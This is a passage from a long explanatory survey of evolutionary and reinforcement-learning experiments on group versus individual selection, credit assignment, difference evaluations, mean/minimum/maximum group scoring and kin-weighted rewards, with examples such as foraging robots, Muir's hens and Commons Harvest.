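As the theory predicts, choosing individual or group selection made no significant difference to clonal groups in any task, because all the members' chances on the roulette wheel go to the genome they share. Truncation selection can favour rare high scores over a better average, so the researchers repeated the clonal experiments with only the best 30% breeding. They again found no significant difference.

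### Solo foraging and the number of genomes

Mixed groups under individual selection delivered nearly every token in the solo task and beat both kinds of clonal group. The mixed groups also tested ten times as many genomes per generation (1,000 in a population of 100 groups, compared with 100 for clonal groups), so their better foraging may not be due to competition between individuals. The clonal groups had a compensating advantage, since ten robots tested each genome at once and its score depended less on luck.

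To separate these effects, Waibel and colleagues ran the task again with 100 genomes in both the mixed and clonal populations. They cut the mixed population to ten groups and gave each clonal group one trial instead of ten, so that every genome had the same amount of testing. Mixed groups under individual selection lost their advantage, which had come from having more genomes. In this task, having more genomes had helped more than scoring them accurately. Mixed groups under group selection still performed worst.

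### Tasks that need two robots

In cooperative foraging, the best clonal groups scored up to 70% higher than the best mixed groups. The choice between individual and group selection made no significant difference to the mixed groups. All ten members of a group receive the same score in this task, so individual selection cannot favor one member over another.

Equalising the number of genomes didn't eliminate the difference. The researchers then also changed the reward so that each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that carried it, instead of 1 point to each of the ten robots. The group still earned 10 points per token, but selection could now favour the carriers. After this change, individual selection clearly outperformed group selection in mixed groups, though it still did worse than the clonal groups.

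Waibel and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arises because coordination is harder in mixed groups. A robot in a mixed group has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with copies of itself. If that explanation is right, clonal groups have an advantage in teamwork unrelated to conflicts of interest, and comparing them with mixed groups will overstate how much of the difference is due to selfishness.

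The costly task gives better evidence about selfishness because the robots can choose between small and large tokens. Clonal groups delivered a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as did mixed groups under group selection. Mixed groups under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones, although each large token was worth ten times as much to the group.

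Mixed groups earned similar total scores in this task under the two kinds of selection (P = 0.49; a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time). Individual selection produced skilled foragers that went after the wrong tokens, while group selection favoured the right tokens but was slow to improve the robots' skill.

### Changing who gets the credit

Another experiment with mixed groups under individual selection isolated the effect of the reward. For the first 300 generations of the costly task, the two carriers of a large token received 5 points each. By the end of that period, the groups were delivering a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then switched to 1 point for every member and continued evolution to generation 500.

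After the switch, the groups turned to small tokens and their total score fell significantly, although the robots and the arena were the same and a large token still earned the group 10 points. Carrying a large token had previously put a robot 5 points ahead of an idle teammate, but now it gave no lead, while collecting a small token still put a robot 1 point ahead.

The average robot therefore ended up with a lower score than its ancestors, although selection copied high scorers in every generation. As on the pasture, a behaviour that left everyone worse off spread because the individuals that adopted it did better than their current rivals. The robots never abandoned the large tokens completely. Waibel and colleagues put this down to the robots' simple networks, which couldn't reliably distinguish the two sizes.

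Sharing the reward for large tokens equally among the members thus made the robots less cooperative. Small tokens still rewarded the individual, so selection among unrelated robots acted on differences in that part of the score. The result therefore does not count against group-average fitness. Under group selection, where small tokens also counted towards a shared total, the robots continued to favour the large ones.

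### Clonal groups as the usual choice

Waibel and colleagues recommend clonal groups when it is hard to predict how much cooperation a task will need. Most of the earlier studies they surveyed combined clonal groups with group selection. Researchers who explained this choice said that such groups are easy to use, need fewer evaluations, work at larger sizes and cope better when a member fails.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) uses the same combination to evolve pairs of simulated e-pucks, small robots common in teaching and research. Both robots in a pair have the same genome, and its score is the average fraction of a one-minute trial that they spend on a patch of food. Each robot can sense the patch only when it is on it, but can send a one-bit signal whose direction the other can detect.

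Montes-Gonzalez used clones and a shared score, which earlier work had found to favour communication, in order to study the value of the information. Three separate runs scored between 0.57 and 0.60, but the robots signalled differently in each. In one, they signalled almost only when they were on the food, in another nearly all the time they were away from it, and in the third never. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, their score rose to 0.93 and signalling disappeared.

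Removing the conflict of interest therefore allowed communication to evolve but didn't guarantee it. Three runs per main condition are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur. Every pair consisted of clones, so the results also don't show how two unrelated agents would have behaved.

Clones are less convenient when a task needs specialists, because one genome has to encode all the roles. Waibel and colleagues didn't test such tasks or groups of partly related robots. Group selection worked poorly for groups with different genomes in all three of their tasks, so a designer who wants such groups has to deal with that weakness.

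### Why group selection is slow in mixed groups

Suppose the average robot delivers half a token per trial and one robot delivers a whole token. Under individual selection on the roulette wheel, that robot leaves twice as many copies as the average. Under group selection, its group of ten delivers 5.5 tokens instead of 5, so the robot leaves only 10% more copies than average. Its nine teammates also leave 10% more, although they delivered only the average amount.

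A robot's own skill also explains little of the variation in group totals. If ten unrelated robots form a group and its total is the sum of what they deliver, each robot's skill accounts for a tenth of the variation and its teammates account for the rest. Running ten trials reduces the effect of lucky starting positions but not the effect of teammates, because the robot has the same nine teammates in every trial.

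This is the credit assignment problem. Selection still favors good robots on average, because they are slightly more common in good groups, but it takes many more generations to make the same progress. The group selection Waibel and colleagues used is equivalent to individual selection on group-average fitness, because each robot's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its group's mean fitness.

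### Difference evaluation

One remedy is to compare the group's result with the result it would have had without the agent. This score is called the difference evaluation. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, write it as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

Here G is the group's result and z is everything that happened in the trial. z₋ᵢ is the part of z that agent i didn't affect, and cᵢ is a fixed, possibly empty, stand-in for the agent.

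If G is the total lifespan of a group and the agent is removed without a stand-in, the difference evaluation equals the agent's own lifespan plus whatever its presence adds to the lifespans of the others. It therefore counts an act's effects on both the actor and the others. In the earlier group of five, the useful act shortens the actor's life by 2 steps and adds a total of 8 to the others' lives. Group-average fitness credits the actor with 1.2 steps, while the difference evaluation credits it with the full net gain of 6. Whatever the other agents do independently of the actor appears in both terms and cancels out.

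The difference evaluation also helps when the whole breeding population lives in one world, where group-average fitness gives every agent the same score. When one of the five agents performs the useful act, its score rises by 6 and each neighbour's rises by 2, so it moves ahead. If it gives up 1 step to take 2 from each of the others, its score falls by 9 and each of theirs falls by 2, so it drops behind. Selection therefore works against the harmful behaviour that own-lifespan fitness rewards in a single world.

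Colby and Tumer tested the idea on simulated rovers. In the smaller version of their experiment, ten rovers start at the centre of a square world containing ten points of interest and have 25 time steps to observe them. The value of an observation is inversely proportional to the square of the rover's distance from the point, and only the nearest rover to each point counts. A rover's difference evaluation is therefore the value of its observation minus what the next nearest rover would have contributed, or zero if the rover is never the nearest to any point. For example, a rover 1 unit from a point receives three quarters of the value of its observation if the next nearest rover is 2 units away.

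Each of the ten places in the team had its own population of 200 neural networks, and the program formed teams by drawing one network from each population. Each method had 50 runs of 3,000 generations. In the baseline method, every rover received the whole team's result as its score.

In this task and another, in which agents had to spread out as far as possible, the difference evaluation improved the teams' performance by up to 50%. The gain reached 75% when Colby and Tumer also tested each agent as a substitute in the best team found so far. Across the experiments, this combined method beat the baseline by an average of 48.7%. Its lead grew as they increased the team from 10 to 100 agents, as one would expect if the baseline's credit signal weakens with group size.

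Colby and Tumer replaced the missing agent with a fixed default value because, in the spreading task, removing any agent always increases the average distance between the rest. Every agent would then appear to be a burden, and the scores would hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones.

The same problem is worse in the pasture from the first section. In a 200-step run, six greedy agents and four moderate ones together exhaust the food and live for a total of about 1,190 steps. If any one of them had been absent, the pasture would have survived and the other nine would have lived for a total of 1,800 steps. Every agent, greedy or moderate, therefore has the same difference evaluation, about −610, so selection on this measure favors neither type.

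If the stand-in is a moderate agent instead, greedy and moderate agents get different scores. Replacing a greedy agent with a moderate one saves the pasture and brings the total to 2,000, so each greedy agent scores about −810. Replacing a moderate agent with another moderate one changes nothing, so each moderate agent scores 0. But the designer has to define moderate behaviour in advance, and finding it was part of the reason for using evolution.

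It also takes more computing. Colby and Tumer could calculate a rover's contribution from the positions recorded during the trial, because a rover that observes something doesn't use it up. On a pasture, removing an agent would change how much food there is at every later step, and therefore what the other agents do. The program would have to rerun the whole simulation for each agent it scored.

### Individual and group scores as separate goals

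A designer can also use both individual and group scores as separate measures. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) evolved teams of three predators to catch two prey that always flee from the nearest predator. The world is a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join, so the prey can't be trapped in a corner. If all three predators only chase, predators and prey tend to go round in circles. Successful teams usually include a blocker that waits at a distance while the others drive the prey towards it.

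The individual scores were the number of prey a predator caught and its final distance from each of the two prey. The team scores were the number the whole team caught and the average distance of all three predators from each prey. A third version used all six scores. The program ranked one predator above another if the first was at least as good on every score and better on at least one, a method called Pareto optimisation.

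Rollins and Schrum call these versions individual selection, team selection and both, but the versions differed only in how they scored predators. As in the rover experiment, each place in the team had its own population, and a predator competed for reproduction only against other candidates for the same place. The program tested each predator in ten random teams, which reduced the influence of any one set of teammates on its score.

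In 30 runs of each version, predators with ordinary networks caught significantly fewer prey when evolution used only the team scores. Those evolved with the individual scores or the combination did about equally well, and both groups caught nearly all the prey.

The team's distance score penalised useful teamwork, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the robot experiments, where individual rewards undermined cooperation. If the prey escapes with two predators 1 square away and a blocker 40 squares away, the average distance is 14. If the blocker had joined the chase and finished 10 squares away, the average would have been 4, and all three predators would have scored better. Rollins and Schrum suspect that this pressure kept dedicated blockers from evolving.

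The individual scores also depended partly on teammates. Once any predator caught a prey, the program set every predator's distance from that prey to zero, the best possible value. A blocker therefore benefited from its teammates' catches, and standing far away didn't lower their scores. It could also make the catch itself, because the prey sometimes ran straight into it. Since blocking benefited the blocker, it could evolve without altruism.

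The team scores were no longer at a disadvantage when Rollins and Schrum gave the predators networks with two sets of outputs and a way to switch between them. One set usually handled chasing, and the other blocking and herding. With these networks, all three versions caught nearly all the prey by about generation 150. A poor result under a group score can therefore come from a badly designed score or a network that is too limited, as well as from a weak signal inherent in group scoring.

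### Muir's hens

William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, began the experiment mentioned earlier, which selected whole families of caged hens, in 1982. Each family consisted of hens with the same father. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that the fall in mortality came with a large increase in egg production:

| Annual result in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
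|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, faster than Muir expected, while the rate of laying continued to rise by about 4% per generation. Egg weight didn't change. Since the selected hens were by then dying no faster than unselected hens in single cages (9.1%), Muir concluded that beak trimming, a common way to limit injuries from pecking, might no longer be necessary.

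Selecting for the success of the cage increased the number of eggs per hen by a factor of 2.6. Survival time roughly doubled, while surviving hens laid about 30% more eggs per day, so most of the gain came from hens staying alive.

Muir's abstract describes only the group-selected line and an unselected control, but popular accounts often present the experiment as a comparison of two breeding methods. ProSocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 14 group selection in the laboratory* describes one line bred from the most productive hen in each cage and another bred from the most productive cages. The experiment is strong evidence that selecting family groups works, but it doesn't compare this with selecting individual hens.

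Other experiments did compare individual and group selection directly. Ellen and colleagues describe one by the biologist Charles Goodnight on thale cress, a small plant common in genetics research. Leaf area changed when Goodnight selected whole groups of plants, but not when he selected individual plants.

Hens with the same father are at least half-siblings, with r of 1/4 or more, so they are more closely related than the strangers in the robot experiments but less closely than the clones. Their relatedness and the selection of whole families both favoured birds that did less harm to their cagemates, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

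### Food that grows back

None of these animals or robots could ruin its food supply by eating too much. The tokens in the robot arena don't regrow, but the program puts out a new set for every trial, so collecting them quickly doesn't reduce the supply in later trials. The e-pucks' patch never runs out, and the hens' keepers supplied their feed. Selfish robots neglected joint work, and selfish hens injured their neighbours. On a shared pasture, by contrast, an agent does harm simply by eating, and cooperation means leaving food it could have taken.

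The results about credit should still apply there. If the benefit goes equally to everyone in a mixed group, individual selection would favor sparing the grass no more than it favors helping with a large token. Group selection with groups of ten would still have nine parts of noise to one part of signal. The hens add evidence that selection on a group's results can lengthen individual lives. The robots can't provide this evidence because they never die.

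Neither experiment can show how selection works when consequences are delayed or have tipping points, because the robots' totals fall gradually as fewer of them help, and each new trial starts with a full set of tokens. Testing whether a fitness measure can prevent a collapse like the one on the pasture requires a food supply that depends on what the agents left behind, and trials long enough for the food to run out.

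## Experiments that change how a group's results become a score

The group scores so far have been sums or means, which count every member's result equally. A programmer can also score a group by its weakest or strongest member. Schossau and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the maximum in the foraging room from the first section, using both clonal and random groups.

### Four food totals under three rules

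Suppose the four agents finish with 60, 50, 40 and 10 pieces of food. Every member receives the group's score, which is 40 if it is the mean, 10 if it is the minimum and 60 if it is the maximum. The table shows how three small changes affect the score.

| Change | Food totals | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 50, 40, 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| The second agent finds 8 more pieces | 60, 58, 40, 10 | 42 | 10 | 60 |
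| The richest agent gives 10 to the poorest | 50, 50, 40, 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| The poorest agent gives its 10 to the richest | 70, 50, 40, 0 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

The mean works like group-average fitness but measures food instead of lifespan. It rises whenever any agent finds more food, no matter who ends up with it. Under the minimum, extra food raises the score only if it reaches the poorest agent, so the group can gain by sharing. Under the maximum, the group gains by concentrating food in one agent, and the other three can help only by feeding that agent or keeping out of its way.

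If the program scored lifespans instead, the minimum would be the time until the first death and the maximum the time until the last. If nine agents on the earlier pasture starved and the tenth lived to the end of the run, the maximum would give their group the same score as a group of ten moderate agents that all lived to the end. With the minimum, nothing that happens after the first death would change the score.

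### Which groups collected the most food

An agent in the foraging room can move, turn, beep to the others, and put food down in front of it or hand food to an agent there. It senses its own stock, whatever is directly ahead, and the others' beeps. Its genome specifies the wiring of a Markov Brain, a network that uses logic gates and arithmetic operators instead of ordinary artificial neurons.

Schossau and colleagues ran each combination of scoring rule and group type 40 times. They also ranked the four agents in each group by food and measured how steeply the totals fell from first to last. They call this slope the despotic index.

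| Scoring rule | Clonal groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | most food, somewhat unequal shares | less food, more unequal shares |
| Minimum | most food, nearly equal shares | less food, fairly equal shares |
| Maximum | less food, nearly all of it held by one agent | less food, very unequal shares |

The clonal groups scored by mean and those scored by minimum didn't differ significantly in how much food they collected. The researchers required a p-value below 0.001 for each of their ten comparisons, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

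The minimum worked well even though it ignores three of the four results. If the agents can divide a full harvest into four equal parts, the best possible minimum is a quarter of the best possible total, so a group that achieves the best minimum also achieves the best total. In a clonal group, the same genome also has to forage from all four corners, and it gets a good score only if it does well from each of them. Weighting the worst trial similarly favours an agent that rarely fails.

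The maximum doesn't have this property. An agent picks up at most one piece in each of the 100 time steps, so on its own it can collect at most 100 pieces from a room of 256 tiles. Schossau and colleagues found that some agents collected very little under this rule. They suggest that these agents were staying out of the main collector's way, or that the group was pooling its food in one agent. Either behavior would raise the group's score, but it would also leave food on the floor or use up time on handovers.

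When a task needs specialists, it is harder to achieve both equal shares and a large total. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained reinforcement learners on three games, including one in which apples keep growing only if agents clean a river, which earns them no direct reward. Across the games, the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing, so the paper reports the lowest agent's return as well as the group total. If one agent spent all its time cleaning, a score based on the smallest harvest would be zero however many apples the others picked. Such a score would penalise full-time cleaning unless the others could hand over some of their apples, as agents can in Schossau and colleagues' room.

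The advantage of clonal groups over random ones is harder to interpret. Schossau and colleagues call the clonal condition "group-level selection" and the random condition "inclusive fitness", but the program selected individual genomes by the same roulette-wheel method in both. The conditions differed not only in who shared a group but also in testing, since the program tested each clonal group once per generation but repeated the random draw four times. Schossau and colleagues describe the random draw as without replacement in one place and with replacement in another. Drawing with replacement would have tested some agents more often than others by chance.

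The room also starts full in every trial, and the paper describes no regrowth and no starvation. So the experiment can show how a score affects sharing and efficient foraging, but not whether agents would leave food to grow back or how long they would survive.

### The missing selfish agents

According to the paper's abstract, agents evolved or trained under the minimum achieved higher individual outcomes than "agents pursuing purely selfish strategies". However, in all six conditions of the main experiment, every agent shared a score with its group, so there were no agents scored on their own food alone to compare with.

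The maximum is the least equal of the three rules, but it differs from selfish scoring. An agent that gives all its food to a richer neighbour raises its own score under the maximum but would lower it under a selfish rule. The very unequal groups in the experiment may therefore have contained agents that gave up food to raise the score.

Scoring each agent by its own food would have made the most difference in the random groups, where it would have rewarded agents for taking food before the others could. Among clones, it should favour the same behaviour as scoring by the group's mean.

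That might not have reduced the group's total. When one robot could move a token alone, Waibel and colleagues got the best results from mixed groups under individual selection, although that advantage came from testing more genomes. Foraging in a room full of food is a similar task, because an agent that eats quickly adds to both the group's total and its own. Selfish agents would probably have divided the food less equally, and they would have had no reason to hand any over.

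### The same rules for agents that learn

Schossau and colleagues repeated the comparison with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates the table from experience. They shrank the room to 8 by 8 tiles and let every agent see all of it. An agent that tried to move onto another's tile gave that agent one piece of food. Training took 10,000 runs of 50 steps each, and the researchers repeated every condition 40 times.

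Learners don't reproduce, so clonal and random groups have no exact counterpart here. The researchers compared one controller that moved all four agents, choosing among 256 combinations of moves, with four controllers that each moved one agent. The single controller collected more food under all three rules. With that controller, the mean and the minimum again beat the maximum. Shares were most equal under the minimum and least equal under the maximum.

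A single controller has an advantage over clones because it decides all four moves together and never has to guess what the other agents will do. Its lead over four separate controllers is therefore weak evidence about kinship. The ranking of the scoring rules is more informative, since it was much the same under two quite different training methods. In a second task, where agents had to cross an intersection and earned more for reaching their goals quickly, scoring by the minimum again led to more equal results and better group performance.

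### Scoring a group by its fittest member

The maximum did much better in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, which the first section introduced as comparing a group's sum with its best member as the score. The "agents" in this model are rules for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold one of three states. At every update, the rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule's fitness is the number of updates before a pattern that starts as a single filled cell dies out. Rules whose patterns never die out, or last more than 3,000 updates, get a fitness of −1.

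This makes long-lived rules hard to find. A small change to a good rule often makes its pattern vanish early or run forever, and an improvement may require several changes that are useless or harmful on their own.

When the program replaces the worst of the 25 groups with offspring of the best, it picks the parents at random from the best group, without favouring better rules. After 5,000 generations, the median fitness of the best rule across 100 trials was 149 when the program scored groups by their fittest member and 48.5 when it scored them by the sum of their members' fitness. A version with no groups and no mixing of parents' rules reached 40.

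The gap is larger than it looks from those numbers, because rules become rarer as fitness rises. In a sample of ten million random rules, those with a fitness above 149 were about 13 times rarer than those above 48.5. The populations scored by their fittest members were also still improving. In 18 longer trials of 12,500 generations, their median reached 276.5, while the populations scored by sums had already levelled off.

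A hypothetical example shows why the maximum helped. Four rules in one group each last 52 updates, for a fitness of 52, while four in another have fitnesses of 100, 10, 5 and −1. The first group has the higher sum, 208 to 114, but the second has the higher maximum, 100 to 52. Selecting by the maximum therefore keeps the second group's three weak rules along with its strong one, and their components can combine with those of the strong rule in later generations.

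The populations in the model differed in the same way. In a typical trial scored by the sum, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same fitness, 52. In one scored by the maximum, only 29 rules shared the best fitness, 167, and the population kept many more distinct rules. The paper compares this to the Baldwin effect, in which learning makes a partly evolved trait useful and so gives evolution time to complete it.

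However, the measure of success in this model favours the maximum. The medians of 149 and 48.5 describe the best rule in each population, and the maximum rewards finding one excellent rule. Comparing average rules might have shown a smaller gap or none. In the foraging room, success meant the food collected by the whole group, so having three weak agents reduced the total.

The rules also never interact, and they have no food to share or ruin. A strong rule protects its groupmates only because the program spares the whole group. The model is therefore evidence that sheltering weak variants can help an evolutionary search, but not that agents will evolve to help one another.

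### Partial traits that survive in groups

An earlier simulation by the same author, in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), shows the sheltering effect in a simpler form. Each of the 1,024 agents has 20 genes that are either 1 or 0. On its own, an agent benefits only if all 20 are 1. Each gene starts with a 30% chance of being 1, so an agent's chance of initially having the full set is about 3 in 100 billion.

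The program then puts the agents into random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member has a 1. Each group has about a 1 in 240 chance of success, so roughly one of the 256 groups succeeds at the first attempt. The program reshuffles the unsuccessful groups at each of 20 time steps, and agents whose groups succeed early are up to 20 times as likely to become parents as those whose groups never succeed. An agent with only some of the traits can therefore reproduce, which lets selection act on partial sets of traits.

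The average number of 1s rose rapidly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, evolution never found all 20 traits. The rise slowed after 16 because a group whose members average 16 traits already has a 97% chance of covering all 20, so an agent gains little from acquiring another. When Houghton also favoured agents that had all 20 traits themselves, the average rose quickly to 20.

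### When each rule gives credit

A small calculation helps explain why scoring a group by its maximum works well for finding rare improvements but poorly for spreading them. Suppose a good forager always collects 60 pieces of food and a poor one 20, whatever their groupmates do, and the program forms random groups of four from a large population. The table shows the difference between a good forager's average score and a poor forager's.

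| Good foragers in the population | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.04 | 29.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 29.2 | 0.04 |

Under the mean, the difference is always 10 pieces, a quarter of the 40 that separate the two types. Under the minimum, a good forager scores 60 only if all three of its groupmates are also good. That almost never happens when good foragers are rare, so selection barely favors them. Under the maximum, one good forager is enough to give the whole group a score of 60. Selection therefore strongly favors good foragers when they are rare, but once they are common, nearly every poor forager has a good groupmate and also scores 60.

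The plateau in Houghton's simulation fits this pattern because a group needs only one member with each trait. The later model fits less exactly because its groups consist of close relatives and the program compares whole groups. It still has to detect a rare improvement among weaker rules, and the maximum works best for that.

In clonal groups, the difference in this example is 40 under all three rules, because a genome's groupmates are as good as it is. The maximum's poor result in clonal foraging groups must therefore have another cause, and a likely one is that food becomes concentrated in one agent. For non-clonal groups, a designer could start with the maximum to find useful behaviour and then switch to the minimum to spread it to every agent, although none of these experiments tried that.

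### Own results, group averages and others' results

No evolutionary experiment appears to have tested own-lifespan, group-average and others-only fitness in the same shared-resource simulation, so the prediction that others-only fitness can reward self-harm among strangers still lacks this direct test.

The closest comparison uses reinforcement learning. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven agents on Commons Harvest, a game in which apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby. A patch that the agents strip completely never recovers. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other six, so its final reward is

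R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s) × (the mean reward of the others)

With s = 1, an agent is rewarded only for its own apples. With s = 1/7, its reward is the group average, and with s = 0, its reward would be the others-only measure. Willis and colleagues tested 1, 1/7 and several values in between, but nothing below 1/7.

They first trained each agent on its own reward and added agents to the game one at a time. With two to four agents, the apples lasted. With five or more, the agents quickly ate all the apples and the total reward collapsed. This agrees with the earlier argument that greed benefits an agent more when more neighbours share the damage. The researchers then took the seven selfish agents and gradually lowered s. The table shows some of the results. Each apple was worth one point, and there were five runs at each value of s.

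| Share kept (s) | Weight of own reward relative to one neighbour's | Mean total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 | 30 |

The large standard deviations in the first two rows show that the runs differed greatly. By s = 0.29, all five runs had recovered. This value of s corresponds to a g of 0.4 on the breeders' index, so the agents stopped ruining the orchard while still giving their own apples two and a half times the weight of a neighbour's.

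Going all the way to the group average brought no further gain. When the researchers started again with agents that had never met any others, the best results came at s = 0.29 rather than 1/7. They suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn which of its actions worked, which is again the credit assignment problem. Even the restrained groups collected fewer apples than a single agent alone in the orchard, so the agents still coordinated poorly after the incentives were fixed.

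Two other studies use formulas that can score an agent only on others' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) let the weight on an agent's own reward range from 1 to 0 and added a preference for equal rewards. In two games, one of them a similar apple orchard, these agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than ordinary learners did. Because the ordinary learners lacked both features, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) set the mixture by an angle, where 0° counts only the agent's own reward and 90° counts only the mean of the others'. It trained agents with different angles together to produce a variety of partners, rather than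 to test how a whole population behaves under one measure.

These learners cannot die, and they improve differently from evolved agents. A reinforcement learner repeats an action that brings it more reward than it has learned to expect, whether or not it does better than its neighbours. All seven agents in one orchard could therefore learn from the group average, whereas evolution would need several orchards to compare.

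## Experiments in which others' welfare enters an agent's score or choices

In the apple orchard, the agents stopped stripping the patches once the researchers gave neighbours' rewards enough weight in each agent's own reward. Others' welfare can also affect what an agent does in other ways.

- *Shared genes.* The program copies each agent on its own result alone. Helping can still spread if the agents that receive help tend to carry the same genome as the agents that give it.
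- *A weight in the reward.* Part of what other agents receive counts towards the agent's own reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour raises the total.
- *A weight in the decision.* The programmer writes concern for others into the rule by which an agent chooses its next move, so neither selection nor learning has to produce it.

Suppose helping costs the actor c and gives one other agent b. The condition for helping has much the same form in each case:

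| Where others count | The actor helps if | What produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared genes, with relatedness r | rb > c | selection over generations |
| Reward, with weight h on the other agent | hb > c | learning during life |
| Decision, with weight s on itself and 1 − s on the other agent | (1 − s)b > sc | the programmer's rule |

Relatedness (r) depends on who lives with whom, whereas a programmer can set h or s to any value. If r is too low to favor helping, helpers leave fewer copies and the habit dies out, but agents given a value of h or s will go on acting on it even if doing so kills them.

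### Robots that could keep or share food

Waibel and colleagues tested Hamilton's rule in 2011 by giving simulated robots an explicit choice between keeping and sharing rewards. Eight robots forage for eight food items in an arena 50 cm across and score by pushing items to a white wall. Two of the three outputs of each robot's neural network set its wheel speeds, and the third determines whether it keeps the reward for an item or gives it away. A robot that keeps the reward earns c. If it gives the reward away, it earns nothing and the other seven robots split b equally.

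A robot's score is the food it kept plus the food it received from others. The program copies genomes in proportion to these scores, across all 1,600 robots in 200 groups. The researchers call the score inclusive fitness, but a robot gets no credit for food it gives away. The score is therefore equivalent to own-lifespan fitness, with food in place of lifespan, and selection acts on individuals.

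The researchers set relatedness by filling the groups with different numbers of clones:

| Members of the group | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight clones | 1 |
| Seven clones and one stranger | 0.75 |
| Six clones and two strangers | 0.54 |
| Two sets of three clones and one pair | 0.25 |
| Eight strangers | 0 |

Here r is the chance that a randomly chosen groupmate is a clone. The robots all looked the same, started in random places and had no memory of earlier encounters, so they couldn't favour their clones.

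Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and ran 20 populations for each combination for 500 generations. At the start, the robots shared about half of the items they delivered. They ended up sharing nearly all of them where r was greater than c/b and almost none where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near a half, but individual populations drifted far from it in both directions. The variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments, as one would expect if selection favored neither more sharing nor less.

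The benefit to the group had little effect on whether unrelated robots shared. At the lowest c/b ratio, 0.01, an item was worth 100 times as much to the group if the robot shared it. Unrelated robots still kept nearly everything, so they gave up about 99% of the points their deliveries could have earned. At the same ratio, robots with a relatedness of 0.25 shared nearly everything.

The researchers avoided setting the cost c to exactly zero because selection then doesn't favour good foragers among unrelated robots. A robot gains nothing by keeping an item, so its score depends entirely on gifts from others, and many populations die out because no robot delivers any food. Others-only fitness has the same problem among strangers, since an agent's own success doesn't enter its score.

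The threshold held even though the genes interacted. In nearly 60% of the researchers' tests, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot also carried another. The payoffs were simple, though, because sharing an item always cost c and gave b, however many other robots were sharing. Waibel and colleagues point out that this leaves out synergy, where acts of help are worth more or less in combination. It also leaves out any dependence on how common helping is, which mattered a great deal on the pasture. The robots also couldn't starve, and nothing they did affected the food supply in later trials. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about when costly help spreads, but weaker evidence about when agents will spare a resource that is close to collapse.

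### Rewards weighted by genetic similarity

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* moves kinship from the copying process into the reward. Each agent has a list of genes, and the similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. If rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, its reward is

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other agents j, and gᵢ and gⱼ are the two lists of genes. The genes do nothing except set these weights. They don't control behaviour, and no agent reproduces.

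The paper illustrates the formula with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. The players have the genes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0, so h is 3/4. If cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 2, for example, the payoffs are:

| Own move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Own reward with h = 3/4 |
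|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, a player rewarded only for its own payoff gains a point by defecting, while a player given the weighted reward loses half a point, so the weighted reward removes the dilemma.

In the main experiment, 64 agents learned to play this kind of game against one another, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. They used Q-learning, as in the foraging experiment with the three scoring rules. Agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see anyone's genes, so they had to learn separately how to play against each opponent. At all three reported ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), agents cooperated with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and defected against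 the rest. With ordinary rewards, all agents defected.

This kind of cooperation doesn't divide the population into teams. Suppose c/b is 0.6, so that agents cooperate if they share at least four of their six genes. An agent with the genes 000000 will cooperate with both 110000 and 001100, but 110000 and 001100 share only two genes, so they will defect against each other.

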